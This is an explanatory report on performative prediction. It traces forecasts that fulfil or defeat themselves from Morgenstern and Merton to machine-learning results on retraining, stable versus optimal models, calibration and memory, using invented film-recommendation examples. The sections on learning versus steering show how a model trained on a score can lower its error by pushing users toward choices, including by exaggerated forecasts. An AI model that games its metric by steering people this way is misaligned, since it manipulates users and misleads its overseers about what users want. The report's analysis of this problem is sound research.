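# Performative prediction of personal choices: when a forecast helps make itself true

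## Forecasts that change the choices they forecast

A prediction is performative when making or using it changes the outcome it predicts. Streaming services do this daily when they predict that a viewer will like a film and put it at the top of the viewer's screen. If the viewer watches the film, the service counts the prediction as correct. Without the recommendation, the viewer might have looked for the same film, chosen another, or watched nothing. The service cannot tell from its record which of these would have happened.

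*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares a video recommendation with a traffic report. The recommendation is self-fulfilling because displaying the video makes people more likely to watch it. The traffic report is self-defeating because when a service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. A warning of a jam can likewise empty a road.

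A choice forecast is a prediction of what a particular person will choose. It may be an explicit probability, but more often it is a recommendation, a ranking, a match score or a suggested sentence, and the person may not recognise it as a forecast. A forecast is shown if it reaches the person or shapes what they see, and withheld if it is only logged and has no effect on them. The film at the top of the screen is therefore a shown forecast, even though the viewer never saw a number. A person's unprompted choice is what they would choose if the system withheld its forecast. "Unprompted" here means only that the forecast is absent, since friends, posters and reviews still prompt people.

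A forecast's influence can also be partial, so the philosopher Matthew Kopec frames the subject in terms of probability in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011). A recommendation that raises a viewer's chance of watching from 30 to 50 per cent has influenced the choice without settling it. Nobody can observe the same viewer on the same evening both with and without the recommendation.

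A forecast can affect a person who never sees it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. One model estimates a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies, as forecast. Another model estimates the risk that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate triggers follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the forecast turns out wrong. The first model therefore looks better if the two are judged only on accuracy, even though the second served its purpose of helping to prevent readmissions.

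### Three questions behind one score

Readers can interpret a claim that a service predicts its users' choices with high accuracy in three ways. It could mean that the service predicts what people will choose after seeing the forecast, what they would have chosen without it, or what they want on reflection, once they know the options and how the choice turned out.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose the service recommends a film to 100 viewers, forecasting that each will watch it, and 60 do. Without the forecasts, 35 would have watched. Suppose also that 45 of the 100 would, on reflection, want to have spent the evening watching it. The service's log records only the 60. That 60 per cent hit rate answers the question about choices made under the forecast, which may be all that an advertiser or a network engineer planning for tonight's traffic needs. It does not measure what viewers would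 have chosen without the forecast or what they would want on reflection.

Some of the extra 25 viewers may never have heard of the film and been delighted by it, in which case the recommendation influenced them by telling them something useful. The gap between 60 and 35 is therefore not in itself a reason to object. People don't necessarily choose what they really want without a recommendation, either, since a viewer left alone may rewatch a familiar sitcom and regret it. For many choices, people arguably have no settled preference until they see the options. These are reasons to keep the questions separate, because a service can do well on one and badly on another.

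For predictions about nature, the first two questions have the same answer. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Halley's comet in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Forecasts of the comet's return do not change its orbit, so an astronomer's record of correct forecasts is evidence about what the comet would have done without them.

### Morgenstern's paradox and Merton's bank

Twenty years before Merton's essay, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern had concluded that this difference between comets and people made economic forecasting impossible. In the 1920s, the Harvard Economic Service published curves meant to chart the course of business, and many economists hoped that new statistical methods would make forecasting reliable. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex to follow such regular patterns. He also argued in a 1928 book that any widely accepted forecast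 "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure," a problem that better data could not solve. Walter Friedman's history *Fortune Tellers* quotes this claim in a passage reproduced in neilseconomics' blog post *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019).

Morgenstern took his illustration from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train to Dover. Moriarty, who is just as clever, will expect that and wait at Dover, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on after all, and the reasoning never ends. Morgenstern added that the problem is worse in an economy, where far more than two people are guessing at one another's moves. The example later appeared in the book on game theory that he wrote with the mathematician John von Neumann.

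But people's reactions can also make a forecast come true. Merton's essay begins with an invented example set in 1932, in which a rumour spreads that a solvent, well-run bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He mentioned its opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote. He worried most that whoever spread the rumour could cite the failed bank as proof of having been right all along, a result he called "a reign of error."

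The essay was mainly about racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Many Black workers, unemployed after the First World War and barred from union jobs, then took the only work open to them, at firms whose workers were on strike. The unionists' forecast was accurate, and they took its accuracy as evidence about the people they had excluded. Some unions later began admitting Black workers, and the strikebreaking virtually disappeared in those industries, which allowed Merton to show that exclusion had caused it. He needed this comparison with places where nobody acted on the forecast any longer, because a count of the excluding unions' correct forecasts could not have identified the cause.

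Merton's definition covers only forecasts that start out false. A film recommendation, however, may well be right about what the viewer would have watched unprompted. In that case the service deserves the credit it gets, but it would get the same credit if the recommendation had caused the choice. The same problem affects anyone who tests theories by their predictions. As Palacio-Vera (2023) states in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, events can confirm a false prediction if it is self-fulfilling and refute a correct one if it is self-defeating.

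Palacio-Vera also has a simple explanation for why Morgenstern and Merton saw opposite effects. Some people, whom Palacio-Vera calls hermits, do the opposite of what they expect everyone else to do, as drivers do when choosing a road. Forecasts addressed to them tend to defeat themselves. Others, called trackers, do whatever they expect everyone else to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and forecasts addressed to them tend to come true.

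### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. They asked whether a forecaster can publish a number, let people react to it, and still be right. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered a forecast of prices. They distinguished private predictions, which outsiders never hear and which therefore change nothing, from public ones. This report calls these withheld and shown forecasts. Simon considered election polls, where a published lead may draw voters to the front-runner (a bandwagon effect) or to the opponent (an underdog effect).

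Simon's argument needs only one dimension. Let *p* be the published forecast, say the share of voters who will back a candidate, and let *R*(*p*) be the share who actually do so after hearing it. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*. The gap *R*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative when *p* is 0, because no vote share is below 0, and it cannot be positive when *p* is 1, because no share is above 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then the gap must equal zero for some forecast between 0 and 1, inclusive. That forecast equals the outcome it causes, and is called a fixed point. This version uses only the intermediate value theorem from a first calculus course; Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result when there are many quantities to forecast at once.

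An underdog effect shows how this answers Morgenstern. Suppose *R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, so that the more support the poll reports, the less the candidate gets. A published forecast of 80 per cent produces a result of 32 per cent, and a forecast of 32 per cent produces about 61. Each of these forecasts defeats itself, as in the Holmes and Moriarty example, but a forecast of 50 per cent produces exactly 50 per cent. A forecaster who knows how people will react can publish that number at the outset.

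A bandwagon effect can make an accurate forecast wrong once viewers see it. Suppose 20 per cent of viewers would choose a film unprompted, and displaying a forecast *p* changes the share to 0.2 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 20 per cent is accurate if the service keeps it private, but if the service displays it, 30 per cent watch. The only displayed forecast that comes true is 40 per cent, twice the unprompted share.

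The physicist John D. Barrow objected to the proof in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. A voter picks one candidate or another, with nothing in between. This objection is weaker against a forecast of a probability than against one that names the choice, because a probability can vary smoothly even when the act cannot. Palacio-Vera raises a more practical objection. To find the right number, the forecaster must know the whole function *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast, and every degree of belief gives a different answer, so the correct forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a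 very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025) returned to the question in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, for the broad setting in which a forecast can change what people do but not the characteristics on which the forecaster bases it. Perdomo proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always make the forecasts match the outcomes on average, and can learn to do so from data without knowing *R* beforehand. The result does not require continuity, which matters in practice because institutions often act on cutoffs. If school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed line, for example, forecasts just under and just over the line lead to different results.

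Such a forecast can still be useless, as Perdomo's own example shows. Suppose people do almost exactly what a forecast of a yes-or-no act says. The true probability ends up 0.01 above the published one if that is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single published probability is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, because the two small errors cancel. But the average squared error, counting the act as 1 and its absence as 0, is about 0.25, no better than forecasting 0.5 every time. The forecaster could cut that error to 0.01 by announcing 0, after which only one person in a hundred acts, or by announcing 1, after which 99 in a hundred do.

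In this example, a forecaster scores best by pushing everyone toward the same choice. The score doesn't depend on which choice that is, or on whether the act is watching a good film or emptying a savings account. Merton's bank works the same way. A forecast of calm or a forecast of a run can come true, but depositors are much better off with the first. Palacio-Vera finds that if a population consists entirely of trackers who fully believe what they hear, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. A forecaster with no idea what people would have done can therefore still be right about what they do. The 1954 theorem guarantees that some forecast comes true, but it doesn't establish whether that forecast serves people well.

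### The idea reaches machine learning

For decades, machine learning researchers took no part in this discussion. Philosophers of science had mostly dropped it too. Kopec describes a consensus, dating from the 1970s, that the problem was minor or easy to avoid. The standard theory of machine learning assumed that data came from a fixed source, unaffected by the model, which suits handwriting recognition better than film recommendation. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt allowed the data to depend on the model in use and named the resulting problem performative prediction. In 2025, Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on the subject.

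Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how the new framework differs from earlier work. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed that the forecaster could get the private prediction right, but a machine-learning model is usually an imperfect fit even to behaviour it has not influenced. The model can affect its inputs as well as the outcome, as when people change their habits to get a better score. The economists also had in mind one authoritative forecast, published to everyone, whose effect on the whole economy anyone could debate in the newspapers. A recommender system, by contrast, makes millions of separate forecasts a day, and each person sees only their own.

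## How retraining can make a forecast come true

After deploying a forecasting model, companies usually retrain it. They record what people do, fit a new model to that data and replace the old one. Without retraining, the model's errors would grow as tastes and catalogues change. But if the forecasts also influence what people do, each new model is partly fitted to the effects of the previous one.

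Suppose 30 per cent of a streaming service's viewers would choose a documentary unprompted. The service forecasts the share who will choose it and shows that forecast to everyone. If the forecast shown is *q*, the share who choose the documentary is 0.3 + 0.6*q*, so raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the share by six. The numbers are invented, and 0.6 assumes a strong influence.

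The service starts with data from before it displayed any forecasts, so its first forecast is 30 per cent. When it displays this, 48 per cent choose the film. The forecast was 18 points too low, so the engineers retrain and display 48 per cent, and 58.8 per cent choose the film. They retrain again and display 58.8 per cent, and 65.3 per cent choose it. The error has fallen from 18 points to 10.8 and then to 6.5, and it keeps falling with further retraining until the forecast settles at 75 per cent and 75 per cent choose the film. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens exactly as often as forecast.

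The share of the audience who would choose the film unprompted was 30 per cent throughout, but inside the company the model would appear to be learning what its audience likes. Simon's forecaster had to know how people would react, whereas these engineers reach a forecast that comes true just by correcting their mistakes.

### Stable and optimal models

A model's risk is its average loss, or penalty for error, on data from a given source. The loss here is the squared error, (*y* − *q*)², where *y* is 1 if a viewer chooses the film and 0 if not. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe the source with a distribution map, a function *D* that gives the data *D*(θ) that would result from deploying any model θ. The data include the outcomes and the features, the facts about people that the model uses as inputs. In the documentary example, the model is the single number *q*, and *D*(*q*) is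 a population in which a share 0.3 + 0.6*q* choose the film.

Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that result from deploying model φ. The performative risk of model θ is Risk(θ, *D*(θ)), its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. This is the error a company sees after launch.

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that results from using it. Retraining leaves such a model unchanged. The forecast of 75 per cent is stable because, when it is used, 75 per cent of people choose the film, which makes it the best single forecast for that population. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that its own use would produce.

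A company can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to the data it already has and seeing whether the new one does better. This test can't show whether the model is optimal because, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, stability concerns a single model, whereas optimality requires a comparison with every other model on data that may never have been collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs even though a better belief may exist.

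### When retraining settles down

Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues found a condition under which it must, and it depends on three quantities.

The sensitivity of the distribution map, ε, is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The shift is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one into the other. When the displayed forecast rises from 30 to 48 per cent, a further 10.8 per cent of viewers switch from not choosing the film (0) to choosing it (1). The data shift by 0.108 for a change of 0.18 in the forecast, so the sensitivity is 0.6.

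The remaining two quantities, γ and β, describe the loss. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl with no flat stretches, and γ is its minimum curvature. If the loss is smooth in the data, its slope changes only gradually as the data change, and β is the maximum rate of that change.

The theorem is that if ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Changing the model shifts the data by at most ε times the size of the change, and this shift tilts the bowl by at most β times the size of the shift. Because the bowl curves at a rate of at least γ, the tilt moves its lowest point by at most εβ/γ times the original change. If that factor is below 1, each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before, and the process converges to one point.

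For the squared error of a single forecast, β and γ both equal 2, so the limit on the sensitivity is 1. The documentary's sensitivity of 0.6 is below that limit, and each retraining leaves 60 per cent of the gap between the forecast and 75 per cent. The forecast starts 45 points below 75 per cent, then is 27 points below, then 16.2. After eight retrainings it is within one point.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can jump between two extremes for ever, however weakly the predictions influence the data. This is because the best model for a loss that slopes in a straight line is always at one end of the range, and a tiny shift in the data can move it to the other end.

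Retraining can also fail to settle when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in behavior. In another of their counterexamples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A bar would behave like this if everyone went when an app predicted a quiet night and nobody went when it predicted a busy one. No forecast is stable in this case, so an app retrained each day on the previous night would alternate between predicting an empty bar and a full one, and would be wrong every time.

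A cutoff can also create several stable forecasts. Suppose the service puts the documentary in the top row whenever it forecasts a share of at least 50 per cent. In the top row, 70 per cent of viewers choose the film; lower down, 30 per cent do. If the service starts with a forecast of 40 per cent, it leaves the film lower down, records 30 per cent, and forecasts 30 per cent from then on. If it starts at 60 per cent, it puts the film in the top row, records 70 per cent, and forecasts 70 per cent from then on. The forecasts of 30 and 70 per cent are both perfectly calibrated for the same viewers, and the service will never record data that contradict whichever one it reaches.

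Because of cutoffs like this, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the older restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". The curvature condition is also a problem for neural networks, whose loss is generally not bowl-shaped in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work by Mofakhami and colleagues that eases this problem by measuring sensitivity to changes in the predictions instead of the parameters. The theorem is best read as an explanation of how a feedback loop can settle down, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular recommender will.

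### Learning and steering

At 75 per cent, the engineers have no reason in the data to change their forecast, but a higher forecast would score better. If a share *s* of viewers choose the film when the forecast is *q*, the expected squared error is *s*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *s*)*q*². Substituting *s* = 0.3 + 0.6*q* gives 0.30 − 0.20*q*², which falls as *q* rises. The expected error is 0.1875 at the stable forecast of 75 per cent, but only 0.10 at a forecast of 100 per cent, when 90 per cent of viewers choose the film.

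A forecast that is ten points out can beat one that is exactly right because the expected squared error is the sum of two terms. The first, *s*(1 − *s*), reflects how divided the viewers are, and the second, (*s* − *q*)², reflects how far the forecast is from the true share. The second term is zero for the stable forecast, but the audience is split 75 to 25. With the forecast of 100 per cent, the second term adds 0.01, but the audience is split 90 to 10 and is much easier to predict.

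Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of getting a good score with a simple identity. Let φ be whatever model produced the existing data. Then

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

The identity holds trivially, since the same quantity is added and subtracted. It is useful because it separates two ways a company can lower its model's error, learning and steering. Learning means fitting how people already behave, which lowers Risk(θ, *D*(φ)), the new model's error on the existing data. Steering means changing how people behave, which lowers the bracketed term, the change in error that deployment causes. The table applies the identity to the documentary, with the viewers who have seen no forecast as the starting data.

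| Displayed forecast | Share who choose the film | Error on existing data (learning) | Change caused by deployment (steering) | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 0.21 | +0.072 | 0.282 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.4125 | −0.225 | 0.1875 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.70 | −0.60 | 0.10 |

The 30 per cent forecast is the best of the three at predicting unprompted choices, but it has the worst score after launch. The 75 per cent forecast predicts unprompted choices poorly. Its error on them is 0.4125, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who knew nothing and always announced 50 per cent. After launch, the forecast's influence on what viewers choose more than makes up for this difference.

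In this example, the steering term equals the share of viewers whom the forecast persuades, multiplied by 1 − 2*q*. It is positive in the top row because the forecast there is below 50 per cent, so extra viewers raise the error. A forecaster can lower the error by moving people towards a choice only when the forecast for that choice is above 50 per cent.

All of these figures depend on the starting data. Suppose the company had kept no records from before launch and started instead from the data on viewers who had seen the forecast of 75 per cent. The same forecast would then have a learning term of 0.1875 and a steering term of zero. The company could report that its current model did no steering, and its arithmetic would be correct for the starting data it used.

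The identity compares one deployed model with another, and the 2020 framework has no separate case for deploying nothing. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out this gap. Because of it, the effect of deployment itself can't be defined without adding to the framework. The problem doesn't show in the documentary example because displaying a forecast of zero happens to leave the share at 30 per cent, the same as displaying no forecast, but a real match score of zero would probably put people off.

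### Who ends up steering

Engineers who only retrain will stop at 75 per cent and never reach the forecast of 100. To reach it, they would have to compare models on the data that each produces, as companies routinely do when they test two versions of a product side by side. Suppose the service shows half its viewers a forecast of 75 per cent and the other half a forecast of 85. In the second group 81 per cent choose the film, and the squared error is 0.1555, against 0.1875 in the first. If the company keeps whichever version has the lower error, it keeps the exaggerated one. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to influence viewers, and a system trained by trial and error on the same score could also learn to exaggerate.

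Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) studied when such a search is easy in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Small adjustments reliably lead to the optimal model if the performative risk is bowl-shaped. Under a further condition on how the data respond, they proved that the risk has this shape whenever the sensitivity is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. The documentary's sensitivity of 0.6 is below the retraining limit of 1, so retraining converges. But it is above the 0.5 limit that guarantees a bowl shape, and the performative risk here is an upside-down bowl with its lowest point at the edge of the range.

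Miller and colleagues also proved that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. Suppose the unprompted share in the documentary example is 20 per cent instead of 30, with the influence still at 0.6. Retraining now settles at a forecast of 50 per cent. This forecast is calibrated, but it has the highest expected loss of any forecast, 0.25, because it leaves the audience evenly divided. Announcing 0 leaves 20 per cent choosing the film, announcing 100 brings the share to 80 per cent, and both have an expected loss of 0.20.

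So far everyone has seen the same number, but recommenders give different forecasts to different people. A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to two groups. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would choose the film unprompted, and each point by which a group's forecast is above or below 50 per cent raises or lowers that share by 0.3 points. Retraining settles at forecasts of about 64 and 36 per cent, and both match what people choose. The forecasts with the lowest performative risk are 75 and 25 per cent, after which 67.5 and 32.5 per cent choose the film. The gap between the groups' choices grows from 20 points to 29 under plain retraining and to 35 under the best-scoring model. Personal forecasts that people tend to follow can therefore make groups more different, which also improves the model's score.

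How much this matters depends on how strongly forecasts influence choices. If the influence in the documentary example were 0.05 instead of 0.6, retraining would settle at 31.6 per cent and the best-scoring forecast would be 30.6, both close to the unprompted 30. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too quickly with the data, the distance between stable and optimal models has an upper bound proportional to the sensitivity of the data to the model. People who think that recommenders barely influence choices can therefore accept the framework and still conclude that ordinary machine learning is a good enough approximation. But they need evidence about the size of the influence, and they can't get it from the log of a settled model, because the log in the example would look the same if 75 per cent of people would choose the documentary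 anyway and everyone ignored forecasts.

### Calibration without any conditions

The convergence theorem requires the forecast's influence to be weak and smooth. Perdomo's 2025 result on forecasters who randomise requires neither condition, and it covers a much stricter kind of calibration than a match between averages. This calibration requires forecasts to be right on average within many overlapping groups at once, such as young viewers, late-night viewers, and viewers who received a particular forecast.

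Before each forecast, one simple algorithm that achieves this weights its earlier errors by how closely those cases resemble the present one. It then chooses a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out, or forecasts 0 or 1 if no such forecast exists. Whatever the person does, the new error cannot reinforce an existing imbalance, so the total grows slowly even in the worst case. After enough rounds, the algorithm stops updating and draws one of its past forecasting rules at random for each new person. The remaining miscalibration shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, as fast as it would if the forecasts influenced nobody.

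Perdomo proved that for yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts calibrated in this way are also performatively stable. They therefore share the weakness of stable models, and the calibrated forecaster in Perdomo's example, who does no better than always announcing 50 per cent, has the worst possible performative risk. Perdomo also explains that calibration is persuasive because the outcomes look exactly as if they had been drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. An observer with only the data could easily conclude that the forecaster was very good and had influenced nothing. Many forecasters treat calibration as the basic test of honesty, and a calibrated forecast does give the correct probability of the outcome once people have seen the forecast, which is 75 per cent in the documentary example.

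Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extended the result to forecasts that change people's features as well as their choices. A single stable model may not exist, as with the bar, and they cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that even when one does, computing it can be intractable if influence is strong. They therefore let the company switch at random among several models. Many standard training methods are "no-regret" algorithms, meaning that their average loss over time comes to match that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a company runs any such algorithm and then picks at random from the models it produced, the mixture is stable no matter how people respond.

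In the bar example, if the engineers retrain the app on all past nights instead of only the last one, full and empty nights average out, and the forecast stops swinging and settles close to 50 per cent. No other forecast would have a lower squared error. But the bar is still either full or empty every night, so the app doesn't help anyone decide whether to go.

"In hindsight" means that the comparison tests whether a different model would have better fitted the data already collected, which the models in use had influenced. It doesn't account for what people would have done under a different model.

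Each round of retraining also requires launching a new model, which limits how many rounds are practical. Farina and Perdomo note in their paper on deployments that a large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method repeatedly narrows the range of candidate models, so each tenfold gain in precision adds a fixed number of launches instead of multiplying them. They also proved that, for high precision, no method can do much better in the worst case. The number of launches still grows with the number of parameters in the model, and the method requires a convex loss, so it suits a small risk-scoring model better than a large neural recommender.

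### When people respond to past recommendations

In the basic framework, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to every model as if it were the first one deployed. That is a reasonable approximation for a traffic forecast but a poor one for taste. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a music platform that builds playlists from predictions of what a person likes. What the person plays next depends on years of earlier playlists as well as today's, and it becomes part of the data for the next playlist.

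Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced a version with memory in 2022. In one form of it, the data in each round are a blend of the previous round's data and the data that the current model would eventually produce if it stayed in place:

*D*ₜ = (1 − α)*D*ₜ₋₁ + α*D*(θₜ).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly people respond. Suppose it is 0.25 for the documentary. The service displays its opening forecast of 30 per cent, and 34.5 per cent choose the film, compared with 48 per cent in the earlier example. The engineers retrain and display 34.5 per cent, and about 38.6 per cent choose it. Retraining still ends at 75 per cent, but each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap instead of four tenths.

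Slow responses make the influence harder to notice. The opening forecast misses by 4.5 points instead of 18, an error engineers could easily attribute to a gradual change in taste. In a one-round trial, displaying the forecast of 30 per cent would add 4.5 points, but it would add 18 if the service kept displaying it.

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the service. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model this by mixing data that depend on the current model with data that depend instead on factors such as seasons, policies or markets. If half the documentary's viewers never see a forecast and the unprompted share stays the same, the overall share becomes 0.3 + 0.3*q*, and retraining settles at about 43 per cent instead of 75. Lee and Zrnic proved that when at least half the data are unaffected by the model, its influence on the rest can be up to twice as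 strong before convergence is no longer guaranteed.

Retraining can keep up with slow changes in the outside world, but when changes are abrupt, each new model fits conditions that no longer hold. Outside changes also make the forecast's own effect harder to measure. In the original example, forecasts of 30 and 48 per cent led to shares of 48 and 58.8 per cent, so an engineer could use the first two rounds to work out how the share responds to any forecast. If the film won an award in the same week, the engineer would mistake the award's effect for the forecast's.

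Farina and Perdomo's November 2026 version covers both of these models and any other way in which people might respond to the full history. With no restriction on the response, there may be no one model for retraining to settle on, so Farina and Perdomo define stability for a whole sequence of models. A sequence is stable if, over the long run, no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the sequence produced. No-regret algorithms always produce stable sequences. This guarantee is very general because stability is a weak requirement. A platform could change its listeners' tastes completely over ten years and still have a stable sequence, as long as its models kept up with the changes.

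Memory also slows the return to the original share when a service stops showing forecasts. Suppose the documentary has reached 75 per cent, with α still at 0.25, and the service withdraws the forecast. About 64 per cent choose the film in the next round, and about 55 per cent in the round after that. The share takes eight rounds to come within five points of the original 30 per cent.

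## What an accuracy score shows about what people want

In the documentary example, the final forecast of 75 per cent exactly matched the share of viewers who chose the film, although only 30 per cent would have chosen it unprompted. The match was poor evidence that the service knew its audience, because an observation supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Similarly, a medical test that is positive for everyone never misses a sick patient, but it is useless for diagnosis.

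Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system's predictions reflect what its users want. If the system's score is four times as probable when they do as when they don't, the odds that they do rise from even to four to one. If the score is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

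### A knower and a coin-flipper

Suppose a forecaster names one option for each person, and let *a* be the share of unprompted choices that it gets right. Showing the forecasts can change this score in two ways. Among people who would have chosen something else, a share *s* switch to the forecast option. Among people who would have chosen the forecast option anyway, a share *r* turn away from it. One reason for turning away is reactance, which means choosing against a forecast because it feels like a limit on one's freedom. The accuracy that the service observes is

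accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*s*.

The first term counts people whose choice the forecaster got right and who kept to that choice. The second counts people whose choice the forecaster got wrong but who then followed the forecast.

Two forecasters predict which of two equally popular films each person will choose. The knower gets 80 per cent of unprompted choices right and nobody follows its wrong forecasts, so *a* is 0.8 and *s* is 0. The coin-flipper picks a film at random, but 60 per cent of the people it gets wrong switch to the film it picked, so *a* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6. If neither forecaster puts anyone off the film it predicts, both score 80 per cent. Thirty of the coin-flipper's 80 points are self-produced accuracy, meaning accuracy that exists only because its forecasts influenced the choices.

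Any tally of shown forecasts, such as 78 correct out of 100, is exactly as probable for the coin-flipper as for the knower, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A million shown forecasts would give a very precise estimate of the 80 per cent accuracy rate, but wouldn't help tell the two apart.

A small number of withheld forecasts would distinguish the knower from the coin-flipper. Suppose 78 out of 100 are correct. Each correct forecast is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable from the knower as from the coin-flipper, and each wrong one is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable, so the likelihood ratio is 1.6⁷⁸ × 0.4²², or about 14.7 million. Someone who initially thought the coin-flipper a thousand times more likely would now think the knower more than 14,000 times more likely. Even 16 correct out of 20 would favour the knower by about 47 to one.

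This calculation treats the 100 choices as independent. If the people were friends who watched the same film together, their choices would be much weaker evidence. The calculation also compares only two candidates, and a forecaster with an *a* of 0.75 would fit the result nearly as well as the knower does.

Even when people have seen the forecasts, a score of 80 correct out of 100 is evidence, by more than 200 million to one, against the forecaster being a coin-flipper whom everyone ignores. But the score doesn't show whether the forecaster knows people's choices, people follow the forecaster, or both. Someone with separate evidence that *s* is small can reasonably take a high score as a sign of knowledge.

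### When a high score is good evidence

If nobody turns away from the forecasts, the formula rearranges to *a* = (accuracy − *s*)/(1 − *s*). A forecaster that scores 90 per cent when at most 30 per cent of people switch must get at least 0.6/0.7, or about 86 per cent, of unprompted choices right, which would be impressive for most kinds of choice. Reactance would raise this minimum, because the forecaster would need more correct forecasts to make up for the people who turned away.

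The conclusion depends heavily on the limit for *s*. If as many as 60 per cent of people might switch, the same score of 90 per cent shows only that *a* is at least 0.75, and if 90 per cent might switch, *a* could be zero. Lower scores also show less. A forecaster that scores 60 per cent when 30 per cent of people switch gets only 43 per cent of unprompted choices right, which is worse than tossing a coin if there are two equally popular options.

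A high score is better evidence that a predictor knows what people want when there are many options. Someone who picked at random from 1,000 equally popular films would match about one unprompted choice in 1,000, and could reach 80 per cent only if nearly 80 per cent of people followed the suggestion. Few people would believe that recommending a film has that much influence. But a streaming service often measures something easier to predict, whether a viewer watches the film it recommended. If even a modest share of viewers watch a film because it was recommended, they can account for a large part of that score.

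Influence can also lower the score of a forecaster that predicts unprompted choices well. Suppose a forecaster gets 90 per cent of unprompted choices right, but a fifth of the people it gets right resent the forecast and choose something else. If nobody switches towards the forecast, the score is 72 per cent. A company that ranked its models by score would choose the coin-flipper over this one.

| Forecaster | *a* | *s* | *r* | Accuracy if shown | Accuracy if withheld |
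|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knower | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Coin-flipper whom people follow | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Knower whom people resist | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 72% | 90% |
| Knower whom some follow and some resist | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, showing people the forecasts changes 16 choices in every 100 but leaves the score at 80 per cent, because eight people switch to the forecast option and eight switch away from it. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that forecasts have no influence.

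### How well a recommender knew its members

Netflix's recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed", according to a 2015 paper by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, quoted in *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). Either knowledge of viewers' tastes or influence over their choices could produce that figure.

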